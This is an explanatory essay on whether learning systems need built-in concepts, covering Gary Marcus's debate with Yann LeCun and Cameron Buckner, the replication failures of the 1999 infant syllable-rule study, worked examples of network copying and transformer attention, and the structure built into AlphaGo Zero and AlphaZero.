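# Do learning systems need built-in concepts? Gary Marcus, deep learning and hybrid AI

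## What Marcus and his critics disagree about

Philosophers have argued for centuries over how much of the mind is present at birth and how much comes from experience. Nativists hold that people begin life with rich mental structure, much of it suited to particular subjects such as language or physical objects. Empiricists hold that people begin with a few general learning abilities and acquire most of the rest from experience. Machine learning researchers face a similar question about how much engineers should build into a system before it starts to learn. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spent many years at New York University (NYU), argues that they should build in a good deal. He thinks a system must start with concepts such as object, cause and variable to learn and adapt well in an open environment, where nobody can list every situation in advance. Many researchers in deep learning,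 the technique behind most current AI, reply that general learning methods acquire such concepts from enough experience, or do without them.

Marcus publicly debated Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Facebook, on 5 October 2017. The host, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, described two camps in its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* One expected general mechanisms for learning from the environment to matter most. The other expected deep learning to stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains. This summary is fair for an event announcement, but it treats several questions with different answers as one.

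### Why no learner is a blank slate

A learner is any system that uses experience to get better at something. In a neural network, layers of simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by an adjustable weight. Training means giving the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning is the training of many-layered networks in this way. As Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism*, such a network begins with virtually no information about its task and can do nothing useful until training has set its weights. This is why it is compared to a blank slate. LeCun also used the term more loosely, for any "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", in a 2018 exchange that The Next Web reported in *World renowned AI experts duke it out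 on Twitter*. He predicted that deep learning in this sense would be part of the solution to general AI. Marcus can agree with that, since he wants to add to deep learning rather than abolish it.

A learner's training distribution is the range of situations its examples come from and how often each occurs. A driving system that learned on dry roads has hardly any ice in its training distribution. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that more data of the same kind will not close such gaps, because real life keeps changing and producing unseen cases. Marcus similarly objects that deep learning presumes a largely stable world.

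Examples alone never settle what a learner should do with a new case. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by simple counting that a learner cannot do without one. Take rules that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. What does 0 give? Sixteen inputs remain open, each with nineteen possible outputs, so 19^16 rules fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19^15 of them turn 0 into 0, exactly 19^15 turn 0 into 1, and so on through all nineteen values. The three observations have not narrowed the answer at all. Most people would say 0, because "return the same number" strikes them as the natural rule. But the rule

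x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

fits the observations just as well, and it gives 9.

With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m cases seen, k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and each possible answer for an unseen input follows from k^(n−m−1) of them. A learner with no bias, which treats all the fitting rules as equally likely, therefore gives every answer a probability of 1/k, which is chance, and learns nothing about unseen inputs. This is an elementary form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996. In Wolpert's version, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50 per cent on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. A learner can beat that on some problems only by falling below it on others.

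Wolpert's theorem does not establish what kind of bias a learner needs. Goldblum and colleagues object that nearly all the problems Wolpert averages over have no pattern, whereas real data can be described briefly. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and online clicks, as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial layout. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simple sequences. A single broad preference for simplicity can therefore work in many fields, and the theorem does not support building in concepts tailored to each one.

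This is a good answer to anyone who takes the theorem as proof of nativism, but it does not refute nativism itself, because simplicity depends on the language of description. As Ebtekar and colleagues stress, a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. One can accept the experiments and still ask whether the learner's language should have terms for objects and causes from the start. Both sides accept the theorem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses it to argue that better performance always requires assumptions about the class of problems.

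### The formula and the ten primitives

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way to keep account of what a learner starts with:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in formats of representation, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. Marcus uses "innate" to mean acquired independently of learning, so a machine's a, r and k are whatever its programmers supply. The formula works as a checklist, but it can't be used to calculate anything because f has no stated form. In a program that classifies photographs, a includes the procedure for adjusting weights, r includes the grid of pixels, k covers any facts about the subject that the programmers wrote in, and e is the collection of labelled photographs. The categories can overlap. For example, Marcus counts the search procedure in a Go program partly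 under a and partly under r.

In this scheme, r and k would be zero for a true blank slate, and a would be minimal, perhaps a single operation for adjusting weights. Marcus cites Wolpert's theorem to show that a cannot be zero, and a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues to show that r cannot be zero. Neither result settles how rich r must be or whether k must contain anything, and the two sides disagree about both questions.

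Some defenders of learning object that evolution is a learning process, so inherited structure is just an older kind of experience. Marcus replies that evolution builds machinery that contains prior knowledge, and that calling it learning doesn't settle what an individual animal or machine needs at the start. Evolution also needs a bias. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature computes one fixed rule, and all rules are equally common at first. The creatures that survive three tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

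For the 2017 debate, Marcus listed ten candidates for what should be built into an AI system. He gave only their names, so the definitions here are the usual ones.

| Candidate primitive | What the learner would have before any experience |
|---|---|
| Representations of objects | A way to treat part of a scene as one thing |
| Structured, algebraic representations | Expressions with parts in roles, so that "dog bites man" differs from "man bites dog" |
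| Operations over variables | Rules that apply to any item put in a slot, such as "repeat X" |
| A type-token distinction | The difference between cups in general and this cup |
| Sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles, enduring individuals | Means to represent groups, places and routes, and to treat a thing met twice as the same thing |
| Affordances of objects | A way to represent what one can do with a thing, such as grasp it or sit on it |
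| Spatiotemporal contiguity | A sense that closeness in space and time links things and events |
| Causality | The difference between producing an event and merely coming before it |
| Translational invariance | A pattern counts as the same wherever it appears |
| Cost-benefit analysis | A capacity to weigh what an action gains against what it costs |

Marcus took the computational items on his list from *The Algebraic Mind*, his 2001 book on the limits of neural networks at the time, and the conceptual ones from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Spelke uses the term "core knowledge" for the few systems of abstract concepts that she believes infants start with. In an email that Marcus quotes, she counted at least six: objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings and their engagement with one another, approximate number, the geometry of navigation, and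 the geometry by which people recognise objects. Neither these six nor Marcus's list includes norms. Spelke did not expect to find many more systems, because the more an infant had, the more information it would need to work out which one to apply. Marcus came to think his own list was too short, because it left out time, which he called a glaring omission, and perhaps the ability to infer what others intend.

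Marcus reached these candidates by a research method he calls top-down, in which researchers study what adults and children can do, infer what they probably start with, and try that as a starting point for AI. This is different from a top-down concept, which is in place before the data and organises them, as the concept of an object would be for an infant who sees things rather than patches of colour. Marcus contrasts his method with a "reductive" one, in which engineers build a system that works and then remove as much built-in structure as they can. Neither method guarantees a particular result, since a top-down study might conclude that infants begin with no concept of an object, and engineers working reductively might find that they could not remove one. Marcus regards neither method as inherently better, but he rejects the idea that less built-in structure is a virtue in itself. For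 example, a robot could learn to walk by falling over, but it may be wiser to build in the ability to walk before it leaves the factory.

### Four claims in one debate

A hybrid system, also called neurosymbolic, joins a trained neural network to explicit symbols or rules, or to search over them. Arguments about Marcus tend to run together four claims, of which only two mention symbols or hybrids:

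1. Every learner has some inductive bias.
2. Designers must build in human-like concepts, such as object or cause.
3. A capable system must use explicit symbols when it runs, wherever they came from.
4. Hybrids are the best engineering choice today.

Evidence for one of these claims can be evidence against another. A network that began without symbols and learned to manipulate them would support the claim that systems need symbols at run time but count against the claim that symbols must be built in. A company might choose a hybrid because its rules are easier to inspect, and still expect plain networks to catch up.

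Marcus holds without reservation that every learner has a bias. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus (2022) argues that at least one learning mechanism must be innate, because otherwise each mechanism would have to be learned by an earlier one, without end. He adds that anyone who accepts this is already a nativist. By that definition LeCun is a nativist too, so the label no longer distinguishes the two sides. Marcus also writes that nativists need not believe in innate knowledge about particular domains, though critics often ascribe that belief to them. His own guess is a mixture of domain-specific and general mechanisms.

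Marcus's position on built-in concepts is more tentative than his reputation suggests. In 2018 he called it an open empirical question whether general AI needs machinery like the human kind, and described his positive argument as weaker than his criticism of other people's claims. He went further in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He wrote "Of course it could" in answer to whether a system could learn symbol manipulation, and said that his 2001 book had called this unlikely but not impossible. He now thinks that either symbol manipulation is innate or something else is, still undiscovered, that indirectly enables a system to acquire it. This is a large concession, because the "something else" might turn out to be a general learning method that LeCun would welcome. But it applies only to symbol manipulation, not to the other items on the list, such as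 objects and causality.

Marcus concedes much less about symbols at run time. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that people learn to use symbols and do not start with them. Marcus replied that how a system arises and how it operates are separate questions, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." But it is hard to tell when a system has symbols. Marcus acknowledges that a network can be wired to carry out logic directly, as Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recognised in 1943. "Explicit" symbols therefore cannot be defined simply as symbols outside the network, and one cannot tell from a good answer which mechanism produced it.

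Part of Marcus's case has also weakened over time. In 2022 he argued that deep learning systems did not start with symbol machinery or reliably acquire it, and cited a language model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. In 2026 Rothschild cited neural systems that beat people at chess and Go and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. Those successes weaken confident forecasts of what networks cannot do, but they don't show whether the networks have acquired operations over variables or solve the problems another way. Some of the systems also rely on search.

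Marcus firmly recommends hybrid systems as an engineering approach, and he regards DeepMind's Go programs as examples. His recommendation is hard to test because the category is so wide. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that researchers use "neurosymbolic" for many ways of combining neural and symbolic methods and have no generally accepted formal definition. Anyone who credits a success to "hybrid AI" needs to identify the symbolic part and show how the system performs without it.

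### What LeCun and Buckner answer

David Chalmers, the philosopher who moderated the 2017 debate, pressed LeCun on the ten primitives. By Marcus's account, LeCun replied that none of them need be innate, and proposed no others. The reply sounds odd from the man best known for convolutional networks, because convolution builds in one of the ten, translational invariance. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so the network detects a pattern wherever it falls. Marcus used this against him, quoting LeCun's own 1989 paper, which said that generalisation improves as more knowledge is built in.

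LeCun explained his reasons more fully in a February 2018 discussion with the Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning, which Abigail See moderated and described in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018). Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data. LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because every structural assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete. He claimed that a similar network without such constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. As an example, he said the brain has no innate convolution yet learns to detect edges much as a convolutional network does.

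In terms of the formula, LeCun holds that more e can make up for less r and k. Marcus doubts that it can with realistic amounts of data and computing power. They therefore disagree partly about how much experience a learner would need. If a learner without a concept of objects can reach the same competence as one that has it, but only with a thousand times the experience, LeCun is right about what is possible. Marcus may still be right about a household robot, which would break too many things while learning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation win in the long run, supports LeCun's view.

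LeCun does not now defend anything like a blank slate. Dupoux and colleagues write that no animal starts from a randomly initialised network, and that the starting state is "by no means a tabula rasa". They propose a machine with one system that learns by observation, another that learns by action, and a hardwired controller that decides when to use each. They also describe simple detectors that evolution has wired in, for direct gaze, looming shapes and heights. In their plan, simulated evolution would set the machine's starting state by running many artificial lifetimes, scoring each one and adjusting the inherited parameters. Engineers would design only the scoring and the environments by hand. By Marcus's accounting, such a machine would start with plenty of a and r, and possibly some k. He and LeCun disagree about how to choose what is built in. LeCun would leave the choice to a search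 process, while Marcus would give it to researchers drawing on developmental psychology. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that adaptability needs strong assumptions about the world, and expect a system to acquire them by predicting raw data without labels.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner rejects how Marcus describes the two sides. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, calls the blank slate a caricature of empiricism, since hardly any empiricist has believed in one. John Locke denied innate ideas but assumed innate faculties, such as memory and the power to combine ideas. W. V. Quine, a leading twentieth-century empiricist, described the behaviourist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck" in innate apparatus. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, recalls that the nativist Noam Chomsky agreed that no rational person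 denies innate structure and that the dispute is about its character.

Buckner therefore draws the line according to how many of the innate resources are specific to one domain. A frog's fly detector, which responds to flies and does nothing except launch the tongue, is highly specific, while a memory that can store any experience is general. His moderate empiricism rules out innate concepts but allows general-purpose faculties, including perception, memory, attention and imagination, each of which engineers can model as a network module with its own wiring. The learner must derive everything it knows about particular subjects from these faculties and from experience. Buckner accepts convolution because he thinks it assumes far less about space than geometry does and also helps with data that are not spatial. He suspects that when LeCun seemed to want even translational invariance to be learned,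 LeCun was objecting to the biologically implausible way in which current networks achieve it.

Buckner's reply to Marcus is the most careful one, and it shows that the two disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. A rule such as "repeat X" applies equally to syllables, shapes and numbers, so operations over variables are about as general as a bias can be by Buckner's own test. Buckner accepts that Marcus asks for fairly general machinery, and that one referee could call "slightly nativist" what another would call "mostly empiricist". He thinks the remaining difference is in the form the bias takes. In his account, nativists want to write it in by hand as symbols with a clear meaning, while empiricists want it to arise from the overall wiring of the network, where it can have effects that nobody planned. The two still disagree outright about concepts such as object and agent, which Marcus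 would build in and Buckner would have the system learn.

Buckner treats this as an open empirical question. He proposes that researchers build abstract knowledge into some systems by hand, give others only general capacities for acquiring it, and compare them on the same tasks. He also warns against using evidence from infants to settle the question in advance. Several well-known findings in developmental psychology have failed to replicate, and he advises nativists to wait until these problems are resolved before they insist on particular pieces of core knowledge.

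## Applying a pattern to items never seen before

The infant findings now in doubt include one by Marcus and three colleagues, who reported in 1999 that seven-month-old babies could learn a pattern of repeated syllables and recognise it in syllables new to the experiment. Marcus has cited this result ever since as evidence that people have operations over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", very early in life. His 1998 argument that standard neural networks cannot learn such operations from examples does not depend on the infant result and has held up better.

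### The syllable experiment

Each baby in the first experiment listened to about two minutes of synthesised speech. Some heard three-syllable sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The recording contained sixteen sentences, each played three times. The test sentences had the same two patterns but new syllables, as in "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed to one side of the baby while a speaker behind the light repeated one test sentence, and the researchers measured how long the baby looked in that direction. Babies often look longer when something is unfamiliar, so a difference in looking time would suggest that they could tell the patterns apart.

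Fifteen of the sixteen babies looked longer during the pattern that was new to them. The average was 9.0 seconds for the new pattern and 6.3 for the familiar one. In a second experiment, the researchers chose syllables that prevented babies from relying on the order of particular speech sounds, and fifteen of sixteen again looked longer during the new pattern. A third experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled syllable, so babies could not tell them apart by the presence of doubling alone. All sixteen looked longer during the new pattern.

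A table of which syllable follows which cannot produce this result. In the ABA sentences, "ga" was followed equally often by "ti", "na", "gi" and "la", so a learner that counted pairs would give each a probability of 1/4 after "ga". It would have no counts for "wo" or "fe", so it would give both "fe" followed by "wo" and "fe" followed by "fe" a probability of zero, and would have no basis for treating one test sentence as stranger than the other. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that babies have two ways of learning, one that tracks statistics and one that finds rules with placeholders.

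The result entered the textbooks, but large replications have failed to find it. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original sound files and 96 babies at four Dutch laboratories. The babies showed no difference in looking time between the new and familiar patterns. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, analysed 650 babies aged five to twelve months from 30 laboratories, using new syllables that are easy to tell apart in many languages. They estimated a difference of zero, with a margin of error from about 3 per cent more looking at the new pattern to 2 per cent more at the familiar one. In the first 1999 experiment the difference was about 40 per cent. Visser and colleagues also calculated odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of no effect, but the narrow margin is better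 evidence because such odds depend heavily on prior statistical assumptions.

The babies did look less and less as the trials went on, so the measure picked up something, but it may still be a poor measure of rule learning. Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, retested babies from the Zurich laboratory six months later. They again found no preference, and a baby's first score barely predicted the second. They conclude that either babies do not reliably form the rule under these conditions, or they can but the task does not detect it well. Testing more babies would not settle which explanation is right. An overview of the wider replication project, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, makes the same general point about current methods.

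Other studies have reported positive results. Visser and colleagues report that a 2019 meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, against 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. But Geambașu and colleagues note that the meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias, which would inflate the average. Marcus can also cite a 2012 study of newborns. The 1999 experiment is no longer good evidence that babies have operations over variables, though none of this shows that they lack them. Nobody doubts that adults have them, so one can still ask whether a network could learn what an adult finds obvious.

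### Why a simple network fails to copy

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) asked what a learner should do after seeing that 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4, 6 gives 6 and 8 gives 8. Most people expect 7 to give 7, but the examples fit equally well with a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones, which would give 6. A common kind of network tends to output 6, and one can work out why by hand.

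The numbers from 0 to 15 can be written with four binary digits, so that 6 is 0110 and 7 is 0111. The network has four input units and four output units, one for each digit, and every input connects to every output. Each output unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1. Such a network can copy its input if each input has a weight of 10 to its own output and 0 to the others, and every bias is −5. An input of 1 then gives a total of 5 and an output of 0.993, while an input of 0 gives a total of −5 and an output of 0.007. Marcus's argument is about whether training will find such weights.

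Suppose that training uses only the eight even numbers, all of which end in 0. The usual procedure changes each weight by

learning rate × input × error at the output,

where the error is the target minus the actual output. Say the network receives 0110 early in training and its last output is 0.4 when it should be 0. The error is −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from the second input to the last output changes by 0.5 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.2. The weight from the last input changes by 0.5 × 0 × (−0.4) = 0. The last input is 0 in every example, so none of the weights leaving it ever changes. They all stay at the small random values they started with.

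Meanwhile, the last output's target is always 0, so training lowers its bias and its other weights until it stays near 0. Suppose its total for 0110 is now −5, and the untrained weight from the last input is 0.1. When the network first receives 0111, only the last input is different, so the total rises to −4.9 and the output from 0.0067 to 0.0074, which still counts as 0. The last input barely affects the first three outputs either, so those digits are correct and the network turns 0111 into 0110, or 7 into 6.

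Nothing the network learned about copying the first three digits carries over to the fourth, because each output learns only from its own errors. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) gives similar results for a multilayer perceptron, a network with hidden layers between input and output. For example, 1111 comes out as 1110. Extra hidden layers do not help, because the weights leaving the last input still never change and the last output still learns to stay at 0. Adding odd numbers to the training data would solve this particular problem, but the designer would need to know in advance which inputs were missing, which is often impossible in an open environment.

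### Replies from network researchers

Several groups built networks that reproduced the 1999 infant result, among them Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes, and Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman. Two other defenders of neural networks, commenting on the infant study that year, agreed with Marcus that a network can generalise to a new item only if the item activates some units that training has already adjusted. But they pointed out that the new item need not overlap with the training items in the raw input, because a network can create the overlap in its internal representations.

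Altmann and Dienes let their network go on learning during the test, so that it came to represent new syllables with the internal units it had used for old ones. Seidenberg and Elman first trained theirs to detect whether a syllable repeated the one before. A learner with this information can ignore the syllables themselves and treat ABA as "different, different" and ABB as "different, same". A simple table of associations will then separate "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe". Marcus objected that Seidenberg and Elman's network needed correct answers while it learned to detect repetition, and that whoever or whatever supplied them was already applying a rule to arbitrary syllables: if X equals Y, answer "same". More generally, he argued that networks that need new items to overlap with earlier ones are unsuitable for tasks in which people generalise without any such overlap.

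The objection is good, but it doesn't show that babies use rules. Babies might hear repetition automatically and learn everything else from statistics. We would still need to explain where the ability to compare any two sounds comes from. If it is innate, babies have at least one built-in operation over variables, though a much smaller one than a system for learning grammar.

Changing how the network represents numbers can also get round the copying problem. If a single unit represents the whole number as a quantity, one weight connects input to output. Training on even numbers sets that weight to 1, so an input of 7 gives an output of 7. Alternatively, the network can keep four digits but represent a 0 by the value −1 and a 1 by +1. The last input is then never zero, so its weights change during training. In the simplest version, which has no hidden layer and starts with all weights at zero,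 training pushes the last output down equally through its bias and through the weight from the last input. When that input switches to +1 for the first time, the two effects cancel, and the output lands exactly halfway between a 0 and a 1, so the network no longer gives a confident wrong answer. Marcus acknowledges in a footnote that success depends heavily on choices like these.

Shared weights are a more general remedy. If all four digits must use the same weight and bias, a network that learns to copy the first three can also copy the fourth without further training. As with convolution, the designer has decided in advance to treat every position the same way. These remedies show that networks can generalise as people do, but they work by changing what is built in.

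### How attention copies an unfamiliar item

The transformer, the design behind current language models, has a more flexible way to copy. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more, called a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label and the value like the contents. To update one token, the network compares that token's query q with the key k of each token available to it, itself included. Leaving out a scaling constant, the calculation is

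share of token i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

output = Σ_i (share of token i) × v_i

Here q·k means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If three tokens score 5, 0 and 0, their shares are 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. The output is then almost exactly the value of the first token, whatever that value is. In the four-digit network, a 1 could pass from the last input to the last output only through a weight that training had never adjusted. In a transformer, the strength of the connection depends on the tokens, and the same weights produce the queries, keys and values at every position.

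This calculation is called attention, and each unit that performs it is an attention head. Earlier researchers had found heads in trained transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token that followed it. Such a head can continue a sequence of arbitrary tokens, but it does so by matching particular tokens. Because the tokens in the ABA pattern differ from one example to the next, the pattern requires a match between roles.

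Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that match roles in Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta. They gave it two complete ABA or ABB examples, made from random English tokens, and a third example without its last token. The model completed 95 per cent of 2,000 such prompts correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between the two tokens in the unfinished example. The tokens were familiar from training, and only their arrangement was new. This makes the test easier than the one the four-digit network failed, where an input had never been active, and closer to the babies' test, since the babies may well have heard similar syllables at home.

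Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one by its role, as a repeat of the first token or of the second.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the two complete examples to predict the role that comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and retrieve it.

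They tested this by transplanting activity from one run of the model into another. In the first run, the model sees the ABA examples "cat lamp cat" and "river spoon river", followed by "coin leaf", so the answer is "coin". In the second, it sees the ABB examples "lamp cat cat" and "spoon river river", followed by "leaf coin". The answer is again "coin", and each complete example ends in the same word as before, but that word has a different role. Moving a head's output from the second run to the first should change nothing if the head represents only the word, but should make the first run follow ABB and answer "leaf" if it represents the role. A small set of heads in the early and middle layers shifted the model towards "leaf". The probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero when the researchers disabled the most influential heads of any one type. When they instead disabled the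 least influential heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to have the same effect.

This is strong evidence that the model uses something like variables for this task, but it comes from one model and one simple family of rules, and the transplants and removals each used only 20 prompts. The variables are also impure, because the heads that represent roles keep some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, as people also do.

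*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports Chen and colleagues' finding that language models form discrete internal states while doing multi-digit arithmetic. The survey also concludes that symbol-like mechanisms depend more on how a model was developed than on its size.

### Is attention a built-in operation over variables?

Yang and colleagues think their results conflict with the claim that networks need innate symbol-processing machinery, and they cite Marcus's 2001 book as a source of that claim. But they also point out that the transformer has two relevant innate features. It measures how similar two items are, and it keeps the information used to find an item separate from the item it retrieves.

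Those features come close to what Marcus asked for in 1998. He wrote that a network could handle variables if it kept them distinct from their current contents, could bind the two together, and could perform operations such as copying one variable's contents into another. In attention, the match between query and key can bind a variable to its contents, and the weighted sum copies the contents. Under the accounting Marcus proposed in 2018, attention belongs in a, the built-in algorithms. The success of transformers therefore does not refute his argument about multilayer perceptrons, which lack attention.

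Marcus deserves only part of the credit, however. In 2020, three years after the transformer appeared, he described mainstream deep learning as largely doing without symbolic machinery, and he listed the transformer among the new architectures that had not made networks' knowledge reliable. But mainstream deep learning already had that machinery if attention counts as an example of it, and if attention doesn't count, Llama3-70B learned to use variables without it.

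The second description seems more accurate. An untrained transformer has attention in every layer but cannot complete an ABA pattern, because its queries and keys are random. Designers supply general ways to compare and copy, and training supplies the roles, the prediction of the next role and the coordination of the three stages. Attention therefore fits Marcus's 2022 concession that a system might acquire symbol manipulation through something else that is innate. It also fits Buckner's moderate empiricism, since attention applies to any subject.

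Nobody has yet measured how much of the result depends on attention's built-in features. Yang and colleagues leave that to future work, but they cite studies in which networks with a stronger built-in bias towards relations learned abstract rules from less data. Llama3-70B needed only two examples of each pattern, but it had already been trained on trillions of words.

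## Learning Go and chess without human games

Unlike Llama3-70B, which learned from text people wrote, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the program in 2017. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. An earlier program, AlphaGo Lee, started by imitating experts and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and, after three days of training, beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. Marcus called DeepMind's work on board games perhaps the strongest argument for relying on experience rather than built-in structure, but argued that it really illustrates the opposite.

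### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). For any position, the network computes a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, called the value, which ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

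The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each branch is a move and leads to the position that would follow. Before each move in a game, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average for each move that led there.

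Suppose c is 1 and 16 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a P of 0.5, a Q of 0.2 and 15 visits. Move B has a P of 0.2, a Q of 0.1 and one visit. A scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 4/16 = 0.325, and B scores 0.1 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.5. The next simulation therefore follows B, which has a lower Q but has been tried only once. If that simulation leads to a position worth −0.5, B's Q drops to −0.2 and its score to about 0.08, and the search goes back to A.

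The visit counts usually point to better moves than the network's own probabilities do. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations went through A, the search gives A a share of 0.75, whereas the network had given it 0.5. The program plays both sides of a whole game in this way, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the actual result and v the value the network predicted, while π stands for the search's share for each move and p for the network's probability. A better network guides the next search to better moves, and these become better targets for the network. Nobody tells the program which moves are good. It needs only the result of each game, which follows from the rules.

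The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. A longer run, with a larger network and 29 million games, produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had nearly the same design but started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. This is convincing evidence that a Go program does not need human games.

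### What DeepMind built in

Silver and colleagues described their program as "starting *tabula rasa*", with no knowledge of Go beyond the basic rules. Marcus replied that the programmers had supplied tree search, convolution, the rules, the layout of the board, and a procedure that exploited the symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board produces an equivalent position, so every position has eight versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and picked one at random whenever the search evaluated a position.

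The two sides largely agree on the facts. Silver and colleagues listed the rules, the scoring method, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries as the program's domain knowledge. They left out tree search because they were listing what another team would need to replace for a different game. Marcus counts everything that was in place before learning began. In his formula, DeepMind had removed human games from e, the experience, while a, r and k all stayed above zero, so "without human knowledge" fairly describes the training data but is misleading about the program.

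Silver and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much the network's design mattered by training four networks on the same self-play games and comparing their strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Adding shortcut connections between layers raised the rating by more than 600 points. Using one network for both outputs, instead of two separate ones, added about 600 more. Human designers chose both changes, though neither is specific to Go.

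Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari video games. The older system had no game rules, no tree search and no way to exploit symmetries, and it received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. It was therefore closer to a blank slate, although it too used convolution. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried this system on Go, failed and not reported it. He offered no evidence for that, but later work has supported his broader inference that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that methods that learn without planning ahead were still far behind in chess and Go.

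Marcus was less convincing when he cited the program's search trees as support for the nativist view that children need innate machinery for handling trees to learn language. A tree of possible moves differs from the structure of a sentence, and he wrote in the same paper that people probably learn to search through moves and countermoves.

### Removing the symmetries and the rules

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each. They stopped using the board's symmetries because rotating the board changes a chess position, since pawns, for example, move only forward. Marcus cited this as a choice that relied on human knowledge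 of chess. But AlphaZero also left the symmetries out in Go, where they would have helped.

AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, after playing 21 million training games of Go, about four times as many. This fits LeCun's view that more experience can make up for less built-in structure, but it does not isolate the effect of removing the symmetries, since DeepMind also made other changes, such as halving the number of simulations per move. In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a leading program whose evaluation formula experts had refined. In shogi, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion program Elmo. The programs ran on different hardware, so these matches do not isolate the effect of learning.

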